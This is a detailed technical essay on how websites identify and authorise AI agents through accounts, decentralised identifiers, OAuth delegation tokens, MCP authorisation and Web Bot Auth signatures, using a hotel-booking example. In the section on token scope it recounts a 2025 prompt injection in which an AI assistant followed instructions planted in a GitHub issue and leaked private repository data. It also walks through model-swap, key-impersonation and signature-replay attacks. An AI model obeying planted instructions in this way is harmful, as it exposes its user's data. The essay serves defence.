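| X | The owner; X itself for the newer bot accounts | Approval of the planned use, possible yearly audit | Allowed with the user's express consent; duty to label unclear |
| Discord | The developer, by choosing the account type | None in the rules cited here | Forbidden |
| Reddit | Reddit, after the developer registers | Registration | Label implies that no person is involved |
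| Bluesky | The owner, voluntarily | None | No rule; the tutorial lets a bot post from an existing account |

### Identities that outlast one platform

A label on an agent's X account does not identify the agent on a travel site. Several proposals would therefore give an agent an identity that it can present anywhere. Most build on the decentralised identifier (DID), a name that its holder can create without any platform's permission.

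*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. The booking company generates a private and a public key and derives the identifier from the public one. Anyone who looks up the identifier receives a short document with the public key and contact addresses. When the agent presents the identifier to the travel site, the site can send it a random value to sign and check the signature against the public key. A valid signature proves control of the private key, but it doesn't prove that the company behind the identifier exists.

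A verifiable credential can fill that gap. It is a signed statement about the holder of an identifier, issued by someone the site already trusts. A business register might certify that this DID belongs to a company in Hamburg with a certain registration number. When the agent presents the credential, the site verifies the issuer's signature, then checks a registry to see whether the issuer has revoked it.

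Registries differ in how far their entries can be trusted. Ramil and colleagues describe one, usually a blockchain, that stores identifiers, their documents and revocations. It protects entries against later tampering but does not correct entries that were false from the start. If a public authority ran the registry, as Senator Warner's bill proposes, officials could verify who is behind each agent before listing it. Ramil and colleagues reject central registrars because operators create, clone and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that do not trust one another. This is a good argument about naming agents but a weaker one about accountability, because a self-issued identifier does not link the agent to a person who can be sued, and someone still has to establish that link.

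Bluesky, which has more than 43 million users, already uses DIDs. Under AT Protocol's labelling specification, a label is a signed object that contains its issuer's DID and the address of the account or post it describes. Users can subscribe to labelling services run by others, so a community group could attach a "bot" label to an account whose owner refuses to add one, and readers could decide whether to trust that group.

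#### A valid name and a different model

None of this establishes which AI model is running. Ramil and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a valid DID, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model, while the name, key and reputation stay the same.

Their remedy ties an identity to a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, the cryptographic key, and the human who delegated authority to the agent. The fingerprint alone would not stop the swap, because a remote site cannot see whether the fingerprinted model is the one answering. The scheme deliberately avoids special hardware that could prove this, so the site has to compare the agent's behaviour with what the declared model should do. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model's outputs vary and that ordinary configuration changes also alter an agent's behaviour, so the site has no stable pattern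 to compare with. A check loose enough to tolerate this variation would probably catch only crude substitutions.

Portability is also limited in practice. Otsuka and colleagues found that the companies now issuing and verifying agent identities use incompatible credential formats and recognise different trusted issuers. Some verify agents much as banks verify new customers, but an agent that passes one company's check may have to be verified again by another.

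### One account, many copies

Anyone who can run an agent can run many copies of it, and the copies can share one account. Suppose the traveller's agent starts 100 copies of itself, each to look into a different hotel, and all of them log in to the agent's account. The site's log then shows one account sending 18,000 requests in 12 minutes, or 25 a second. The site can infer that several processes are running, but it cannot tell from the account name which one made a given booking. It can therefore reward or punish the copies only as a group. If one copy follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page and starts making fraudulent reservations, blocking the account also stops the other 99.

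Some security rules make it harder to tell copies of an agent apart. Each of X's newer bot accounts has one valid token at a time, and issuing a new token cancels the old one. This lets an owner whose token has leaked cut off the thief with a single command. But an owner who runs ten copies of an agent on one account must use the same token for all of them, so X cannot use tokens to distinguish the copies.

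Decentralised identifiers have the same weakness, because the operator can install the same private key on any number of machines. Otsuka and colleagues consider it impossible to enforce the uniqueness of an instance without hardware protection. A chip that never releases its key would tie signatures to one machine, although that machine could still run many copies of the agent.

Identifying the population of copies is usually enough for billing, since the traveller's card is charged whichever copy made the booking (whether the traveller is legally responsible for every copy is a separate question). To reconstruct a mistake, the site also needs an identifier for each copy or session. Population-level identification works worst for reputation, because ninety-nine careful copies can earn a good rating that the hundredth, running with different instructions, uses to get a large reservation without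 a deposit.

### Banned agents with new names

Blocking an account works only if a new one is hard to get, and on social platforms new accounts are evidently easy to get. X said in August 2026 that it had found a network of 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which were posting against AI data centres (TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). Removing only those 200 would have left 199,800 in the network. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks. These figures count only the accounts the platforms caught, so they don't show how many remain, but continued removals at this rate suggest that accounts are easy to replace. Ramil and colleagues make the same assumption in their threat model, in which attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost.

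Bluesky prohibits creating new accounts to evade a ban, and X prohibits using several accounts to do so. To enforce either rule, the platform has to recognise the returning owner, even though the new account is designed to hide who that is.

Limits on the number of accounts work better because a platform can enforce them without knowing who the owner is. By default, X allows each developer project one of its newer bot accounts. A spammer who wants 1,000 of them needs 1,000 projects, or a plan with a larger allowance. Linking each agent to a human account also helps, since a platform can extend a ban on the agent to the person. This works only as well as the platform's control over human accounts, which is why some platforms are turning to proofs of personhood.

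A travel site can also limit what a new account can do. It might let an unknown agent search and reserve, but require a deposit for any booking above 100 euros until the account has completed ten paid stays. A banned agent that returned with a new account would have to build up that record again. The same limits apply to honest newcomers, however, and a fraudster can get around them by buying an account with a good history. Discord's guidelines prohibit trade in accounts and Bluesky's prohibit selling them, but a travel site would struggle to notice a sale if the new owner behaved like the old one at first.

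### What an account does well

Despite these failures, an account works better than any finer identifier for some purposes. It survives a dropped connection, a new password and a software update. On X, when an owner revokes a bot's token, the agent can no longer act but the account remains, so the agent's past actions stay attached to one name. If the travel site works the same way, a traveller who discovers a bad booking can stop the agent at once without destroying the evidence.

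People can also read the label. A hotel clerk who sees "Automated by" and the traveller's name above a message learns that software is writing and whom to contact, without checking a signature. How far the clerk can trust the label depends on who linked the account to the traveller. Anyone can write "run by Ms Keller" in a profile, but if the site requires her to confirm the link, an impostor cannot get it to display her name.

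Most of the work is in opening, linking and labelling the account, which takes the same effort whether the agent makes one booking or 200. That effort is worthwhile for an agent that returns to the same site, but much less so for one that an operator creates for a single task. Companies that open an account for every such agent end up with many accounts to manage. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in businesses, which found that they outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1.

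For these reasons, a separate, linked account is the best default for an agent that returns to a site on its principal's behalf. Using the traveller's account is tolerable if the site logs which app acted. A shared service account suits tasks such as reading public timetables, where the site has little need to know who the customer is.

An account's stable identity is useful, but it also makes the traveller easier to track. If the agent uses one portable identity everywhere, 30 hotels can pool their records of where the traveller stayed and how much each stay cost. The operator can prevent this by giving the agent a different identifier for each site, but then neither a good reputation nor a ban will carry over from one hotel to the next.

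## Issuing a credential for one session

An account gives the agent a lasting name, but the agent doesn't need lasting access to make one booking. The traveller can instead approve a token for this task alone. The token identifies both the traveller and the agent, and it expires soon after the 12-minute session ends. It can identify the traveller by a pseudonym, so that 30 hotels cannot easily pool their records.

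### From consent to token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the current access rules of MCP, an open standard that connects AI agents to outside tools and data. The rules follow the usual OAuth sequence. If the travel site offered its booking functions through MCP, a session would start like this:

1. The agent's software asks for hotel prices without a token. The site refuses, and its reply lists the permissions needed and shows where to find the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens for the site.
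2. The software opens the traveller's browser at the authorisation server. It sends its own client identifier, the permissions it wants (the "scope"), the site where it wants to use them, and a hash of a secret it has just generated.
3. The traveller logs in on that server's page and approves the request.
4. The server sends the browser back with a one-time code, and the software exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. Anyone who intercepts the code cannot use it without the secret.
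5. The software attaches the token to every request. The site checks that the token is genuine and still valid, that the server issued it for this site, and that it covers the action.

Only the third step needs a person, so one approval covers all 180 requests.

Many authorisation servers issue the token as a JSON Web Token, a signed set of named fields called claims. The `sub` claim identifies the subject, here the traveller, and `client_id` identifies the software that requested the token. The site can learn from these two claims which app acted for which traveller, but not whether the traveller or the agent was using the app.

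### The actor claim

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020; RFC 8693) defines a claim that removes this ambiguity. The standard distinguishes impersonation, in which the site cannot tell the agent from the traveller, from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and visibly acts for the traveller.

To obtain a delegation token, the booking company's software sends the authorisation server one token for each of them:

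```
grant_type      token exchange
subject_token   (token identifying the traveller)
actor_token     (token identifying the booking agent)
audience        travel-site
scope           search reserve message
```

The server validates both tokens and can reply with a new one containing these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "travel-site-login",
  "aud": "travel-site",
  "sub": "keller",
  "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" },
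  "scope": "search reserve message",
  "nbf": 1796479200,
  "exp": 1796480100
}
```

The `act` claim identifies the actor, `iss` the issuer and `aud` the site that may accept the token. The times `nbf` ("not before") and `exp` (expiry) are in seconds since the start of 1970. Here they are 900 seconds apart, so the token works for 15 minutes.

If the software leaves out the actor token, the result can only be impersonation. Even when it sends both tokens, the server decides whether to include both identities in the token it issues, so a booking company that wants its agent to be visible depends on the site's cooperation. The traveller's token can also include a `may_act` claim identifying the agent entitled to act for them, which lets the server refuse an exchange attempted by any other agent.

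### Adding a second agent

Suppose the booking agent hands the hotel search to a specialised agent run by another company. The booking agent obtains a token addressed to the hotel agent, which exchanges it for one that works at the travel site:

```
{
  "iss": "travel-site-login",
  "aud": "travel-site",
  "sub": "keller",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" }
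  },
  "scope": "search",
  "nbf": 1796479320,
  "exp": 1796479620
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. The new token lasts five minutes and allows only searching, but the format doesn't require the scope to shrink, so the authorisation server has to refuse any exchange that asks for more than the original token allowed. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, South (2025) warned that chains of agents lack clear mechanisms for this narrowing. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), some newer credentials enforce this narrowing cryptographically, so an agent can pass on part of its authority but cannot add to it.

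Under RFC 8693, the travel site must base its access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. If the site has banned the booking agent for fraud, it can see `booking-agent` in the inner claim but may not refuse the request for that reason, so the banned agent can keep acting through the hotel agent.

The rule is understandable, because the site cannot check the inner claim itself. It has to trust that the latest issuer copied the chain faithfully, as *OAuth Actor Receipts* (IETF, 2026) explains. That draft would let sites demand signed evidence of each earlier step. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical standards, but most of its drafts on actor chains are individual proposals that it has not adopted. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines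 six formats for a chain, some of which disclose only part of it. A booking company might choose one of those to avoid revealing its suppliers.

A chain is even harder to maintain if the hotel agent books on the hotel's own website, which has a different authorisation server. IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) proposes a way to carry the traveller's identity and permissions from one server to the next. Otsuka and colleagues think OAuth handles a single delegation well but not a series of them. Until that changes, the booking agent should make the reservation itself and give the hotel agent only a short-lived search token.

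### Proposals for agents and their uptake

Token exchange has been a standard since January 2020. Since then, proposals for AI agents have mostly concerned what other information a site should receive and how to get companies to use the standards.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) also uses the example of a holiday booking. A traveller could put card details in the agent's prompt and ask it to respect a budget, but the agent might then overspend if it behaved unreliably or was attacked. The paper favours authorising the agent at particular booking services that already store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit. Each service should be able to verify that its visitor is an AI agent, which person it acts for, and that this person has permitted the action.

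For this, they extend OAuth and OpenID Connect with a signed delegation credential that also describes the agent, including its limitations. They illustrate the need with a diagnostic agent that cannot process video but logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor who can watch video, so it doesn't ask a person to review the video the agent skipped. A booking agent's limitations are less dangerous, but a site's operator might want to know that the agent cannot read a floor plan.

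Nine months later the OpenID Foundation's paper, with the same lead editor, still listed true delegation as an unsolved problem, because agents' actions often couldn't be told apart from their users'. South considers existing OAuth adequate when one organisation controls the systems and the user is present. The booking fits that description during the 12 minutes the traveller waits, but not when the clerk replies six hours later. A family sharing one agent is also a poor fit, because no popular protocol supports an agent that works for several people with different permissions.

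The paper also predicts that people will face thousands of authorisation requests and approve them by reflex. A session token means fewer requests, but each approval covers more, so the traveller has more reason to read the list of permissions.

MCP, the most widely used of the new agent protocols, has adopted part of this programme. Its original design had no authentication. The revision of 28 July 2026 keeps authorisation optional, but a server that supports it must reject tokens issued for any other service and must not pass the agent's token on to a third party. The revision also discourages "dynamic client registration", which lets any software register itself and which South criticised for creating large numbers of anonymous clients. It recommends that agent companies instead publish a description of their software at a web address they control, which becomes the client identifier.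 This does not protect software on the traveller's own laptop, because another program there can use the same local address.

The revision also removed the protocol's own session. According to *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, a guide by the software vendor Composio, each request is now independent of the others and includes the name and version of the software that sent it. That name is self-declared, like a user-agent string, so the token is the only evidence of identity that links the 180 requests.

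MCP's list of underlying standards includes neither token exchange nor tokens bound to a key. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the revision clarifies established practices and introduces no fundamentally new ones. The security company Tigera concludes in *MCP’s Auth Hardening* that the protocol still leaves agent identity, delegation and audit to whoever deploys it. A travel site that follows the protocol will reliably learn which traveller approved which software, but it may not learn that a second agent is involved.

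NIST's project is at an earlier stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a practice guide with worked implementations, and its standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running software. The first phase covers agents inside companies and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. To the travel site, the booking agent is one of those external agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for 10 November.

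NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based partly on those responses, explains that consumer agents are harder because the site has little control over how a stranger's agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, which develops passwordless login standards, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

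### An agent in the traveller's own browser

It is often easiest to let the agent control a browser in which the traveller is already logged in. This works on any site, while a delegated token works only if the site has built an authorisation server and an interface for agents.

The agent then skips all five steps, because the site's cookie is already in the browser. The traveller sees no consent page, and the site receives nothing that identifies the agent or limits what it may do. The requests also come from the traveller's own machine, so they lack the data-centre address that can reveal a remote agent.

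Kalyanasundaram points out in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that an agent in the user's session cannot have less access than the user. An agent sent to book one room could also cancel next month's trip or read old invoices. Because the site has no separate credential to revoke, it can stop the agent only by logging the traveller out.

South says that such agents bypass the authorisation controls built into software interfaces, and that sites may respond by closing off the open web unless agents can prove who they are. One remedy is for the agent to sign each request. Protecting the cookie would not help, even with device-bound session credentials, an emerging technique that NIST describes. The browser proves that it holds a key, so a cookie copied to another machine is useless, but the agent passes this test because it is using the browser that has the key.

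A site can ask for a fresh login before a payment, which stops an agent that has only the cookie but not one that can also open the traveller's password manager.

### How session tokens fail

A delegated token avoids these problems but can leak. NIST reports that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the damage. Many services also issue a refresh token, which the software can use to get new access tokens without asking the traveller again. A thief who copies the refresh token keeps access after the access token expires, so MCP requires the authorisation server to replace refresh tokens regularly for software that cannot securely store its own secret.

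A short token lifetime does little against an attacker who controls the agent. Such an attacker can request new tokens, as the industry group NHIMG notes.

#### Too much scope

An agent can also misuse a token that nobody has stolen. Kalyanasundaram recounts that in May 2025, security researchers planted instructions in a public issue on GitHub, a site for hosting code. An AI assistant connected to GitHub through MCP read the issue, followed the instructions and leaked data from its user's private repositories. The token was valid and belonged to the right user, but it gave access to far more than the task needed. A token limited to public repositories would have contained the damage even if the assistant had still followed the planted instructions.

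A token exchange can also give an agent more access than it needs, because a token that lists several permissions and several sites grants every permission at every site. An agent that requests "search" and "pay" for three sites gets six rights, though it may only need to search all three and pay at one. Requesting a separate token for each site avoids this.

#### Tokens that outlive the task

An authorisation server sets a token's expiry time before the agent starts work, and it receives no signal that the booking is finished unless the agent's software sends one. A one-hour token for a 12-minute booking therefore stays valid for 48 minutes longer than needed. Refresh tokens can extend access much further, which some agents need. Tabata notes that agents may continue working long after the user has left, and the MCP revision explains how agents can request refresh tokens, although the server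 may refuse.

#### Late revocation

Suppose the traveller withdraws consent in the fifth minute. The authorisation server can refuse to issue new tokens at once, but a site that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting the existing token until it expires. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, guidance for the login systems of research institutions, says that such tokens cannot in practice be revoked. The site could check the token with the authorisation server at every request, but that would mean 180 checks for one booking.

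The delay can be longer when a second agent is involved. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the old token does not generally cancel the new one. If the hotel agent obtained a one-hour token in the fourth minute, it could keep working for 59 minutes after the traveller withdrew consent in the fifth. The authorisation server can limit this delay by never letting a new token outlast the old one.

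*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a more precise remedy, VERA, a system that records delegations as a graph and revokes individual links. If one of several customers sharing the hotel agent withdrew their delegation, the agent could still work for the others.

### Binding the token to a key

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), standardised as RFC 9449, makes a stolen token much less useful. The agent's software generates a private and a public key, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The software sends a short statement with every request, signed with the private key and containing the type of request, the address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token. The site verifies the signature and checks that the key matches the fingerprint.

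A thief who finds only the token in a log cannot use it, because they cannot sign the statement. If the log also contains a signed statement, they can repeat only the same kind of request at the same address, so a statement for the price list does not work at the checkout. The statement also stops working once it is too old or the site recognises its identifier.

NIST says that DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft, but it leaves several problems open:

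- The signed statement does not cover the body of the request. An intermediary that handles the decrypted traffic could change 240 euros to 2,400 without invalidating it.
- Malware on the agent's machine can copy the key. A protected key store prevents copying, but malware can still ask the store to sign.
- The GitHub attack would still succeed, because the hijacked assistant would sign its own requests.
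- Copies of the agent can still share one key.

A key-bound token therefore needs a narrow scope and an early expiry, like any other token. NIST likewise enforces time limits on device-bound browser sessions even when the browser proves that it has the key. DPoP also adds a signature and a check to each of the 180 requests. A site can avoid that work by verifying one signature at the start and issuing an ordinary session credential, but anyone who steals that credential can then use it.

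### A token for the booking

For the booking I propose three separate grants, because the agent needs some permissions for minutes and one for weeks.

| Grant | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Search, reserve and message hotels, on this travel site only | 15 minutes, bound to a key, no refresh token |
| Payment | The exact amount to one named hotel | One use |
| Follow-up | Read messages about this reservation | One hour at a time, renewable until check-in |

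A 15-minute token covers the 12-minute visit with a small margin and matches AARC's recommended minimum for tokens that a site checks without contacting the issuer. AARC's default is one hour, but a thief who copied a one-hour bearer token in the third minute would have 57 minutes to use it, compared with 12 for a 15-minute token. A five-minute token would give the thief even less time, but the agent would have to renew it twice during the visit. That would require either two more approvals from the traveller or a refresh token, which would be more valuable to a thief. If the booking takes longer than 15 minutes, the traveller has to approve again, which is reasonable for a task that should be nearly finished.

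The booking token leaves out payment because a simple scope such as "pay" has no upper limit. MCP lets the agent request the extra permission at checkout, but its software should then request the old permissions too, so the traveller would approve a broader token than the payment needs. A single-use approval for 240 euros, confirmed separately, avoids this.

The follow-up grant exists because the clerk may reply hours later. It is read-only, so a thief could learn the traveller's plans but could not agree to anything in their name. If the clerk's reply needs an answer, the agent can alert the traveller, who approves a new 15-minute session to send it.

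## Signing each request

A session token is good evidence of which traveller approved a booking, but weaker evidence of whose software is making the booking, because the software often supplies its own name. An agent that only reads public pages may have no token at all. Request signing identifies the agent's operator in both cases. The operator signs requests with its private key, and a site can check the signature even if it has never dealt with that operator before.

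### User-agent strings, IP lists and robots.txt

Sites have long relied on the user-agent string, which any client can fake. Even an honest agent may have a reason to send a misleading one. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that an agent driving Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison found that a request from ChatGPT's agent had the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser, and only its signature headers revealed the sender. Under the federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which asks for an accurate user-agent string, such a request might count as undisclosed even though its operator had signed it.

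An IP address, the number a machine connects from, is harder to fake because the site sends its reply there. OpenAI and Google both publish the address ranges their bots use. However, an address identifies a network, which several companies may share. If the booking company rents servers from a cloud provider, its addresses belong to the provider, and another customer may have used them last month. A company can buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major describe this as slow and expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

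The robots.txt file lists which crawlers may fetch which pages of a site. It doesn't identify anyone, because the crawler itself reads the file, finds the rules for its name and may or may not follow them. According to Search Engine Journal, Google-Agent ignores robots.txt because a user triggers its visits, so keeping it out requires the same controls as keeping out a human visitor.

An operator could also agree on a secret with each site. This works for a few partners, but a booking agent that may visit any hotel's site would need a separate secret for each hotel.

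### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a February 2024 standard for signing selected parts of an HTTP message. Under RFC 9421, each application decides which parts to sign and how the recipient finds the public key. In Web Bot Auth, Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google specify both for bots.

A signed request carries three extra headers, which are lines of information sent ahead of the message body:

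- `Signature-Agent` gives the web address where the operator publishes its public keys.
- `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts in order, followed by some parameters.
- `Signature` contains the signature itself.

The agent must sign its `Signature-Agent` entry and either the site's host name (`@authority`) or the request's full address (`@target-uri`). The signature must include four parameters: the time of signing (`created`), its expiry time (`expires`), a fingerprint of the public key (`keyid`), and a fixed tag, `web-bot-auth`, which marks the signature's purpose.

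#### The signed text for one request

In the second minute of the booking, the agent asks the travel site for hotel prices in Lyon with the request `GET /hotels?city=lyon`. The example below follows the draft's test vector for Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm. (A test vector is a worked example that programmers use to check their code.) The booking company's software first assembles this text:

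```
"@authority": travel.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://booking-agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
    ;created=1796479320
    ;keyid="k7Qm...x2c"
    ;expires=1796565720
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The last five lines are a single line in practice, and the fingerprint is shortened here. The two times are 86,400 seconds apart, so the signature lasts 24 hours, the longest period Meunier and Major recommend. The test vector also includes the optional nonce and algorithm name.

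The software signs the text with the company's private key and sends only the signature, in the `Signature` header. The site rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against that version, so the two texts must match exactly. SeatGeek, a ticket seller that wrote its own code to check ChatGPT's signatures, lists mistakes that break this step, such as adding a second pair of quotation marks around the operator's address or assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order.

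#### Finding the right key

The site needs the company's public key to check the signature. By default, it fetches a file called the key directory from a fixed path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, on the domain in `Signature-Agent`. The directory lists the company's current public keys, and the site uses the one whose fingerprint matches `keyid`. The site keeps a copy of the directory, so it can check all 180 requests after one fetch.

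The operator can instead point to a plain key file or to a client metadata document, the kind of software description that MCP recommends for OAuth. A company that already publishes such a document could use it both to request tokens and to sign requests.

A site must look up each key by two things together, the address that published it and its fingerprint. Suppose a site stored keys by fingerprint alone. An attacker could then pass as the booking company in three steps:

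1. The attacker publishes a key of their own at `evil.example` and sends the site one honest, signed request. The site fetches the key and stores it.
2. The attacker signs a second request with the same key but writes `booking-agent.example` in `Signature-Agent`.
3. The site finds the fingerprint in its store, the signature passes, and the site logs the request under the booking company's name.

The company couldn't detect this attack or stop it by changing its keys, because the site never checks the company's key directory. The attack fails if the site accepts only keys that `booking-agent.example` has published.

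At an IETF meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Without the private key, the copyist cannot sign new requests, but could try to register the key as their own. The directory can guard against this by signing its response with the private key for each public key it lists, which a copyist cannot do. Meunier and Major recommend this but do not require it.

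Fetching the directory is also a risk for the site, because a stranger chooses the address. An attacker could supply the address of a machine inside the site's own network and use the site to reach it. The draft therefore advises sites to refuse private network addresses and to limit the response size and how long they wait for it.

### What a copied signature can still do

The signature on the price search covers the host name and the operator's address. It does not cover the method (`GET`), the path (`/hotels`), the query (`?city=lyon`) or a body. Someone who copies the three headers from a log can attach them to a request for the site's review pages, or to one that makes a reservation. The signature remains valid because the lines it covers have not changed. It works for any request to the travel site until 14:02 the next day, almost 24 hours after the agent finished.

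A copied signature is useless at any other site because it was made for a different host name. A dishonest hotel that receives the agent's signature therefore cannot use it to pass as the agent at a bank.

Signing every request does not by itself identify every action. The booking company could compute one signature at 14:00 and attach it to all 180 requests, and each would pass the check. Meunier and Major advise against this, but a site that requires only the minimum has no reason to reject the reused signature. The site can establish only that the company signed something for `travel.example` that day. If the company later denies making the reservation, the signature does not settle the dispute, since anyone who had seen an earlier request could have reused it.

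How much a thief gains depends on what the site grants to signed agents. The thief still needs the session token to reach the traveller's bookings. With the signature alone, the thief can pass as the company's agent on public pages, for instance to copy 100,000 reviews, and the site may then block the company. If the same log contains a bearer token, the thief can act in the traveller's account too. The company can also sign the header that carries the token, so that nobody can combine the signature with a different token.

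#### Covering the whole request

The operator can narrow what a signature is valid for by making it cover more of the request. The table shows what someone who copies the headers from the payment request could still send to the travel site before the signature expires.

| What the signature covers | What a copyist can still send |
|---|---|
| Host | Any request to the site |
| Host and method | Any `POST` request, including a new reservation |
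| Host, method and path | The payment confirmation, with any query and any body |
| Host, method, path and query | The confirmation for this booking, with a different amount in the body |
| All of these and a digest of the body | The identical request, any number of times |
| All of these and a nonce that the site checks | Nothing, once the original has arrived |

The agent sends a digest, which is a short fingerprint of the body, in the `Content-Digest` header. The signature covers this header but not the body, so the site has to recompute the digest and compare it with the one in the header. If it skips that step, an intermediary can change the amount and leave the old digest in place.

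With full coverage, the signed text for the payment looks like this:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": travel.example
"@path": /checkout/confirm
"@query": ?booking=7731
"content-digest": sha-256=:9fKc...Tq0=:
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://booking-agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
    ;created=1796479860
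    ;keyid="k7Qm...x2c"
    ;expires=1796479920
    ;nonce="Zr81...Wg=="
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The draft leaves these additions optional. It doesn't require the digest, on the grounds that most automated traffic is `GET` requests, which rarely have a body, and that agents would have to hold back every body until they had computed its digest. That is a fair argument for crawlers, but a booking agent's riskiest requests are the ones with a body.

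Signing more of the request also makes the signature easier to break by accident. A proxy, a server that passes requests along, may reorder the query or rewrite the path, and the check then fails even without an attack. Cloudflare's guide for bot operators, *Web Bot Auth*, advises signing the body's digest only if there is no risk that the body will change on the way to Cloudflare. Meunier and Major suggest signing individual query parameters to avoid the reordering problem, but Cloudflare does not support this in its checker and recommends signing the whole query.

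The ChatGPT request that Willison examined falls in the table's third row. Its signature covered the host, method, path and operator's address, and was valid for an hour. The path does not include the query, as SeatGeek also notes, so someone who copied the signature could have reused it within that hour with different search terms or, on a `POST` request, a different body.

Even a signature that covers the whole request identifies only that request, which may be just part of a transaction. Many checkout pages set the price in one step and send only "confirm" and a booking number in the next. The signed body of the second request would not include the 240 euros, and the site would need its own records to show which price the agent had accepted.

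#### Nonces

The draft adds no nonce rules beyond those in RFC 9421. A site that runs on several servers must share its record of used nonces among them, or an attacker can send a copied request to a server that hasn't received the original. Many sites will skip this check, partly because of the storage it requires.

Cloudflare recommends including a nonce but currently doesn't check it. A site that relies on Cloudflare for checking therefore gets no replay protection from the agent's nonce. The site can add its own protection, for example by answering a payment request with a demand for a new signature over a nonce the site chooses, which the draft permits.

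A nonce keeps a signature from being used twice, but the signature must also cover the whole request to keep an attacker from attaching it to a different one. If it covers only the host, an attacker who intercepts the request can hold it back and send a different one to that host with the same signature and unused nonce. If it covers everything, the attacker can at most deliver the request that the agent meant to send.

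#### Expiry

An expiry time limits how long a copied signature stays useful, whatever the signature covers. For the price search at 14:02, a 24-hour signature would stay valid for 23 hours and 50 minutes after the 12-minute visit ended. A one-hour signature, as in the ChatGPT request, would stay valid for 50 minutes after the visit. Cloudflare says one minute is often sufficient, in which case the signature would expire at 14:03.

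The operator has little reason to make signatures valid for 24 hours. Software can sign each request as it sends it, so a long validity period mainly helps an operator who reuses signatures or whose clocks are unreliable. If the period is too short, the signature may expire before it arrives. The site can also set its own limits. It could accept day-old signatures on requests for timetables but refuse any payment request whose signature is valid for more than a minute.

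Patton (2025), also of Cloudflare, proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy sent over another connection would fail even within the first minute. The September draft does not include this protection.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed the parts of the message it covers. The address is the identifier, which a site can log, rate-limit or block, as it does now with IP addresses.

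The signature does not identify the user. The booking company can sign requests for all its customers as `booking-agent.example`, and Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people, because sites could use them to track those people. The site still needs an account or a session token to connect the booking to the traveller.

The signature also does not identify the running copy of the agent if several copies share a key. The draft recommends separate keys and directories for agents that an operator wants to tell apart. A company could in principle issue a key for each copy, but a key that lasts 12 minutes gives a site little to recognise later.

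A signature also doesn't show good intent or permission. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If a site blocks that domain, the fraudster may return the next day with a new one. Meunier and Major acknowledge that the protocol, which is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, does not try to prevent this. The signature doesn't cover the traveller's 200-euro limit either, because the protocol defines neither authorisation nor delegation.

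Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator but describes access as "intermediary", meaning end users can control the bot. Blocking the address therefore shuts out all of the agent's users, as blocking a shared service account would.

### Replacing keys and losing them

The identifier is the address, so the operator can replace a key without losing its reputation. It publishes the new key next to the old one, starts signing with the new key, and later removes the old one. A site that logs only the key's fingerprint will treat the operator as a new visitor after each key change, so it should log the address.

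The draft has no way to revoke a key. If a thief copies the booking company's private key, the company can remove the public key from its directory, but each site will keep accepting the key until the site's stored copy of the directory expires. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours. If the travel site fetched the directory a minute before the company removed the key, it would accept the thief's requests for almost 24 more hours.

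A stolen key is worse than a copied signature because the thief can sign new requests of any kind, with full coverage and fresh nonces. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that works faster than the directory, but short lifetimes help only against copied signatures, because a thief with the key sets the expiry time of each new signature.

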